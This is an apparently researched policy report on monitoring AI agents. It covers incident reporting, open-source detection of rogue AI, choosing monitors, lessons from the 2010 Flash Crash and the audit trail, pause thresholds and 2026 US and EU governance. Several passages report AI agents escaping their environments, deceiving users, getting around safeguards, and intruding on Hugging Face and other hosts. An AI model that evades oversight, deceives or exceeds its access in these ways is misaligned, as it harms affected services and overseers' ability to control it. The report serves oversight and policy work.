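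The ratio needs no measure of exposure, and under-reporting doesn't distort it as long as people are equally likely to report each kind of problem for every product. But a ratio of 5 doesn't mean five times the risk. Shopping agents make more payments than coding agents, so a fairer comparison would include only other shopping agents. A news story about duplicate payments could also prompt the agent's customers to check their bank statements and report what they find.

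The ratio can also point to the wrong component. Suppose 40 of the shopping agent's 200 reports involve version 2 of a payment tool, and those 40 include 18 of the 20 duplicate payments. Duplicate payments then make up 45% of the reports involving that version and about 1% of the rest, so the tool is a much more likely cause than the agent. If all 18 payments also went to the same shop's selling agent, the fault might arise only when the two products interact.

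An authority could discover this only if each report recorded the model version, every tool and its version, and the other agents involved. Drug report forms similarly have space for the patient's other medicines as well as the one the doctor suspects. Reports would also need the exact time, since a hosted model can change while keeping the same name. Few customers know any of these details, so the product would have to fill in that part of the form from its own logs.

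Analysts can record every detail of an incident without testing every combination of details. With 100 model versions, 200 tools and 50 counterpart agents, there are a million possible combinations, and 10,000 reports would leave at least 99% of them empty. Analysts would do better to screen products first and look at tools and counterparts only where a product stands out.

### Looking for signs in public

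Some AI failures leave public traces even if nobody files a report. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether open-source intelligence, the systematic analysis of publicly available information, could detect AI systems operating outside human control. It draws on a review of research from several fields and interviews with 14 specialists, including people from cybersecurity, AI safety and human rights investigations.

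They consider two scenarios. In one, an agent escapes its environment and acquires computing power or money. In the other, an organisation gives an AI system legitimate access, and the system gradually drifts from what the organisation intended. The study rates 12 traces by how feasible they are to monitor and how much they would reveal. Six of them are:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
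| Conversations that users share, showing manipulation or disobedience | High | High |
| Work that goes far beyond what the task required | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copies on other computers | Low; high with regulators' access | High |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that suggest drift | High | Medium |
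| Activity at inhuman speed or without breaks | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

Shared conversations have produced the most evidence so far. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 transcripts that users posted between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour, such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last.

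As with any other count, that rise may have come from more people using agents or from strange transcripts becoming more popular to share. The researchers would need to know how much use the posts came from each month before they could say that the systems themselves had become worse.

Bollinger and colleagues expect many warning signs to appear only as patterns across scattered sources, such as a change in a model's behaviour across many deployments. No single customer could see such a pattern, just as no single shop among the 300 could, but public posts from many customers could reveal it without any of them sharing their logs.

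The study is less convincing about network traffic. It calls the connections to AI providers the most reliable detection point available and says that outsiders can monitor them without special access. But it also says that cloud providers and sellers of model access hold this information, and its interviewees found rogue agents hard to distinguish from ordinary automated traffic. An outside group would probably need the providers' help.

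The study appeared in June 2026, before there was a confirmed case to test its methods on. After the Hugging Face intrusion a month later, independent researchers connected the messages on public wikis to OpenAI's agents only once OpenAI had identified itself as the source. Open sources helped show how far the activity had spread but gave little early warning.

### A warning, a trend or a cause

The evidence an authority needs depends on what it wants to say. In the duplicate payments example, 20 reports are enough for a warning. The authority could tell customers to check their statements and ask the supplier to investigate. If the warning proves mistaken, people will have lost a few minutes.

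To say that duplicate payments are becoming more common, the authority would need the number of purchases in both periods and some reason to think that customers report the problem as readily as before. Public databases rarely provide either. For self-driving cars, mandatory crash reports and mileage figures come close to providing both, so that classification is the best supported of the five.

Establishing the cause requires logs or an experiment. The supplier could repeat the same purchases in a test system with versions 1 and 2 of the payment tool. If only version 2 charged customers twice, the supplier would know that the new version was the cause. If neither did, the supplier could then add the shop's selling agent to the test.

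## Deciding who runs the monitoring and who may act on it

A warning doesn't oblige anyone to act. If the supplier in the duplicate payments example refused to investigate, somebody would need the power to demand its logs or stop its agents. The organisations best placed to notice a problem across many companies often lack that power.

### Four possible monitors

An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum has plenty of expertise because its members build the models. But it can get only the data its members agree to share, and a body funded by members' fees will find it awkward to announce that a member has a serious problem.

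A marketplace operator has a record of every transaction on its site. It can require agents to have logging and a stop switch before they enter, and it can act within seconds. But it knows little about what agents do elsewhere, and it usually earns a commission on the sales that a pause would prevent.

A government agency can cover every company in its country and fine those that withhold data. But it has to follow legal procedures, which take time, and compete for specialists with companies that pay far more.

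The fourth option is an independent organisation with a legal right to the data. The US National Transportation Safety Board works roughly this way. It can demand evidence after an accident but can't fine anyone. METR and Redwood Research had some of that independence when they investigated OpenAI's agents, but they had no legal right to anything OpenAI preferred to withhold.

| Monitor | Coverage | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Power to compel data |
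|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Members only | High | Low | Fast between members | None beyond what members accept |
| Marketplace operator | Its own platform | High on transactions, lower on models | Low | Seconds | Strong, through its terms of entry |
| Government agency | One country or bloc | Varies; hard to recruit | High from companies, lower from politicians | Slow without emergency powers | Strongest |
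| Independent organisation with legal access | Whatever the law grants | Depends on funding | Highest | Suited to investigations, not emergencies | As strong as the law behind it |

No single monitor does everything well, so it makes sense to divide the work. A marketplace is the natural choice for stopping agents quickly, and an agency for demanding records. An independent organisation that has sold nothing to the companies involved could then analyse records from several of them.

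*The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, by Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), suggests using finance as a template where the largest risks come from shared infrastructure. In those cases, they expect licences for suppliers, certification of models and independent safety bodies to matter more than audits of the companies that use the models. Finance has also spent heavily on trying to monitor a whole ecosystem.

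### The Flash Crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. About 14% of securities fell by at least 10%, and some traded for one cent. Two regulators had to work out why: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

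Twelve days after the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the CFTC and SEC had only working hypotheses about its cause. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes the difficulty of reconstructing a few hours of trading from hundreds of millions of data points. Trades took microseconds, but collecting records from different firms and exchanges was neither standardised nor fully automated.

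The final report on the crash came out almost five months later, on 30 September, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The Los Angeles Times (2010) wrote that, according to the report, a computer program sold a very large number of futures contracts in 20 minutes with no limit on the price, so it kept selling as prices fell. Traders then sold other securities, and the programs of some high-frequency trading firms left the market altogether. The interaction between the programs caused much of the damage.

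In 2012 the SEC adopted a rule requiring exchanges to build a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders and trades across US share and options markets, and in 2016 it approved their plan. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, points out in its defence of the system that the database was producing enforcement cases by December 2022. SEC staff used it to uncover an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which a trader bought or sold just ahead of a large investor's orders. Any one of those trades could have passed for a lucky guess, and the pattern appeared only when staff compared the trades with the investor's orders.

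That case came more than twelve years after the crash. By then, the CAT's annual running costs were well above the 2016 estimate. The SEC (2026) attributes this partly to unexpectedly heavy trading. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Wins Case Over SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025) reports that the system was set to cost Wall Street billions of dollars in fees.

Much of the legal fight has been about who pays for the CAT. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that let exchanges pass all their CAT costs on to brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a trade association sued, and in July 2025 an appeals court struck down the plan but left the database running. According to the law firm Katten in *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*, the court objected that the exchanges could pass on all the costs while controlling the budget, and that the SEC had relied on outdated economic analysis. A two-year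 interim arrangement now divides the CAT costs for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*.

The exchanges may soon lose control of the database. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking it over from 29 exchanges and associations and paying for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. The brokers' association SIFMA had lobbied for this, and *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the existing governance for "insular decision making" and large cost overruns. SIFMA is not neutral, because its members have been paying the bills, but the court's reasoning supports part of its complaint. An AI monitoring body could avoid this dispute if whoever set its budget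 also had to pay a good share of it. If the body were publicly funded, though, a hostile legislature could close the system by refusing to pay.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A regulator can make record-keeping a condition of the licence that brokers need to operate, but nobody needs a licence to run an AI agent. A share order also has to reach a broker or an exchange before it has any effect, whereas an agent can send a fraudulent email or break into a server without going through any such intermediary.

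Market records are also simpler than agents' records. A share order specifies a security, a quantity and usually a price. An agent's records may contain pages of free text, and even short ones can be ambiguous, like the wholesaler's order for "400" paper cups, which gave no unit.

This second difference is easier to overcome. Financial records had no common format in 2010 either, and regulators made the industry create one. Agents' payments would be a sensible place to start, because banks and card companies are licensed and already record the amount, time and account. They could add fields for the agent, its model version and its principal. Recording every conversation would cost far more and reveal far more about people.

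### From an alert to a pause

Whoever runs the monitoring needs a set of responses that match the strength of the evidence.

| Step | Who could take it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the deployer and others affected | Anyone who knows whom to contact | The message sits unread |
| Limit the rate of purchases, messages or logins | A marketplace, website or model provider | Honest users wait too |
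| Revoke a credential | Whoever issued it | The agent has another, or services don't check |
| Pause every agent that shares a model, tool or owner | A marketplace, for agents on its platform; a model provider, for agents using its service | Agents stop halfway through a task |
| Resume | Whoever ordered the pause | The fault returns |

Responses don't have to follow a fixed order. A stolen credential should be revoked at once, but a rise in late deliveries may never justify more than a message.

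An automatic trading pause worked during the Flash Crash of 2010. At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago exchange CME detected that the next trades in its main share-index future would set off a cascade of automatic sell orders. It paused trading in that contract for five seconds, and the price then rebounded. A single case doesn't prove that the pause caused the rebound, but regulators expected exchanges to propose similar pauses for individual shares, to give buyers time to return.

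The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares that afternoon, but other venues carried on as normal. The CFTC and SEC reported that some people thought sell orders had moved to venues with fewer buyers and pushed prices down further, while others thought the slowdown had helped to absorb the selling. AI agents could cause the same problem if one marketplace paused a group of faulty shopping agents and they went to a rival, whose customers would suffer instead. To prevent this, marketplaces would have to agree beforehand to honour one another's pauses, at least for a short time.

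CME had also set the trigger and length of its pause in advance, so nobody had to find the right official in the middle of a crash. Its five-second pause would be too short for most faults in AI agents, because someone may need to read logs. A marketplace could make each pause expire after an hour unless a named person renewed it and gave a reason. It could then let 1% of the agents resume, check their transactions, and let the rest resume in stages.

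Some agents should not stop abruptly. An agent that has paid for a hotel but not yet received the booking needs to complete or cancel the transaction, and a hospital's ordering agent needs a person ready to take over. Deployers would have to plan for this before joining the marketplace.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose an alert has a probability p of being genuine. A pause costs C whether or not the alert is genuine, and prevents harm worth L if it is. Pausing is worthwhile on average when:

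p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

In an invented case, 1,000 agents that use the same payment tool make 20,000 purchases an hour. Pausing them for an hour costs 50 cents a purchase in lost sales and delay, or €10,000 in total. If the tool is faulty, it charges twice for 5% of purchases, which is 1,000 duplicate payments an hour. Each costs €40 to fix, or €40,000 in total. The marketplace should therefore pause the agents if the alert has more than a 25% chance of being genuine. It shouldn't pause them if only one in seven such alerts is genuine, as with the price screen described earlier.

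The marketplace could still take a cheaper step by asking customers to confirm any second payment to the same shop within an hour. This might prevent 90% of the harm, worth €36,000, at a cost of €1,000, so it would be worthwhile at a probability of only 3%. Halving the number of purchases would be less useful, because it would halve both the cost and the benefit and leave the threshold at 25%. Rate limits work better against behaviour that spreads between agents, because halving the agents' contacts can end an outbreak.

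The threshold drops sharply when the harm is severe. If the alert suggested that the agents were about to do €10 million of damage to a hospital's computers, a pause costing €10,000 would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.1%. But a monitor that acted on every alert with that probability would order about 999 unnecessary pauses for each necessary one. Sidhu and colleagues warn that staff already have to check large numbers of alerts, and that catching incidents without overloading them may get harder as systems grow. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that staff who have seen hundreds of false alarms may be slow to believe a real one. For severe but unlikely harms, it is often better to block the riskiest actions temporarily and spend the first few minutes gathering evidence that would raise or lower p.

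The formula also doesn't account for who pays each cost. Suppose the marketplace bears the full €10,000 cost of a pause but only €10,000 of the €40,000 cost of duplicate payments, with customers and banks bearing the rest. The marketplace then gains nothing by pausing, even when it is certain that the fault is real. A regulator, by contrast, is biased towards pausing, because it loses no sales during a pause but the public will blame it for a disaster. Agreeing on fixed triggers in advance would reduce both problems. Making the marketplace pay for more of the harm would also help.

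### Where nobody can order a pause

The three tiers that Reid and colleagues describe also determine who can take these steps. A company can take all of them with its own agents, and a platform operator can take them under its rules, but in open environments no existing organisation is responsible for some of the risks.

If 1,000 agents with unknown owners attack 50 websites, each site has to notice and block them on its own, and an agent that fails at one can continue at the other 49. In July, for example, Hugging Face could shut intruding agents out of its own systems but couldn't stop the agents themselves, which were running at OpenAI. Model providers can cut off agents that use their services if a victim can tell them which accounts to look for. Courts can order a company to shut down a server, but usually only in their own country and rarely within minutes.

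No provider can switch off an open-weight model running on a private computer. However, running many agents at once on such a model usually takes a lot of computing power, which many people rent, so cloud and hosting companies can observe some of this activity.

A host knows who its customers are and how much computing power they use, but normally not what they use it for. A customer who rents eight chips for 30 days uses 5,760 chip-hours, and the bill looks much the same whether the chips run a university's chatbot or hundreds of agents that send scam messages. Hosts are therefore more useful for tracing and stopping harmful agents than for finding them. If a bank reports that a wave of fraud came from a particular internet address, the host can identify the customer and cut off the server.

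To make this work, hosts would need to check customers' identities and keep billing and connection records for a fixed period. Offenders could use stolen cards, spread the work over several hosts, or rent in a country that doesn't cooperate. They could also use other people's machines, as OpenAI's agents did on Modal, so that the account records would identify the wrong person. Requiring hosts to inspect what customers run would catch more, but every law firm and hospital that rents a server would lose its confidentiality.

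### The surveillance objection

Critics strongly object to the CAT on grounds of privacy and freedom. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in the financial sector" in *Victory for liberty*. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which supported the lawsuit over funding, objects that Congress never authorised the CAT (*In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order*, National Law Review, 2025). Citadel Securities and its allies have since challenged another SEC order on the CAT, and in May 2026 Senator Tom Cotton and 11 other members of Congress filed a brief supporting them.

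Plaintiffs in a separate Texas case argue that the data collection violates the Constitution. While that case was on hold, the SEC reduced the personal information the system collects and allowed some older records to be deleted. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues in response that an agency cannot fix a constitutional defect by changing its own rules, and that only a court can settle the question.

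These critics object to a database of share trades, and a central store of AI conversations would be far more revealing because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. Officials with access to search for people planning attacks could also use it to find people planning protests. Thieves could steal everything in a single break-in. Removing names would offer only limited protection, as Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have re-identified people in pseudonymised or aggregated data.

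Defenders of the CAT can reasonably point to the front-running case. Staff found the scheme because they could search everybody's trades, including those of millions of innocent people, for a pattern that nobody had reported. If AI companies keep their own records and answer only specific questions, a monitor can count known harms across all of them but is less likely to find new ones. That loss seems worth accepting for records of conversations. The case for a searchable central record is stronger for payments between companies' agents, because those records reveal much less about anyone's private life.

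The history of the CAT suggests some precautions. Legislators could explicitly authorise the monitoring and list its permitted uses, which would answer the objection about Congress. The SEC cut back its collection of personal data only after years of dispute. A new system could leave out most of that data from the start and delete the rest on a schedule. The monitor could log every search and an outside body could inspect the log, so that an official who looked up a former spouse or a political opponent would risk being caught.

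### Who has these powers at the end of 2026

The newest American arrangement is a voluntary accord that President Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Under it, companies will work with independent auditors, who assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their systems don't hack into others "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

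The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met the White House's AI task force. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He ran the SEC while the exchanges were building the CAT.

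The article *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments with dates involves comparing one company's records with another's, so six good audits could still miss a pattern spanning all six companies. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud hosts, did not sign. Trump has also said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he did not name any members.

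*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company teams and the auditors they hire | None | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December |
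| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Revised bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Models need approval before release | Bill, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block release and order emergency halts | Discussion draft, not law |
| EU AI Office | Its own staff and experts it appoints | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force; enforcing since August |
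| National AI safety institutes | Government researchers | Generally none | Operating, mostly with companies' consent |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which would bring a company's own costs closer to the total harm in the calculation above. It would also turn CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, into something closer to a regulator, with the power to limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

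Quick passage looks unlikely. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next. The FRONTIER Act has also lost Republican support. Jay Obernolte sponsored the July version, which aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), but he has not formally joined the revised bill.

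The EU AI Office has the strongest powers already in force, since it can demand information from developers, fine them and restrict their models. The AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere exchange methods through an international network and could supply some of the expertise regulators lack, but in most cases they cannot force a company to cooperate.

Nearly all these powers apply to one developer or one model at a time, so they are poorly suited to faults that arise between systems. If 1,000 of the 100,000 agents that run on a model share a faulty payment tool, withdrawing the model would also stop the 99,000 agents without the fault, and it would not stop agents that use the same tool with a different model. The marketplace where the agents trade could pause only the faulty ones, but so far no law requires it to have that ability.
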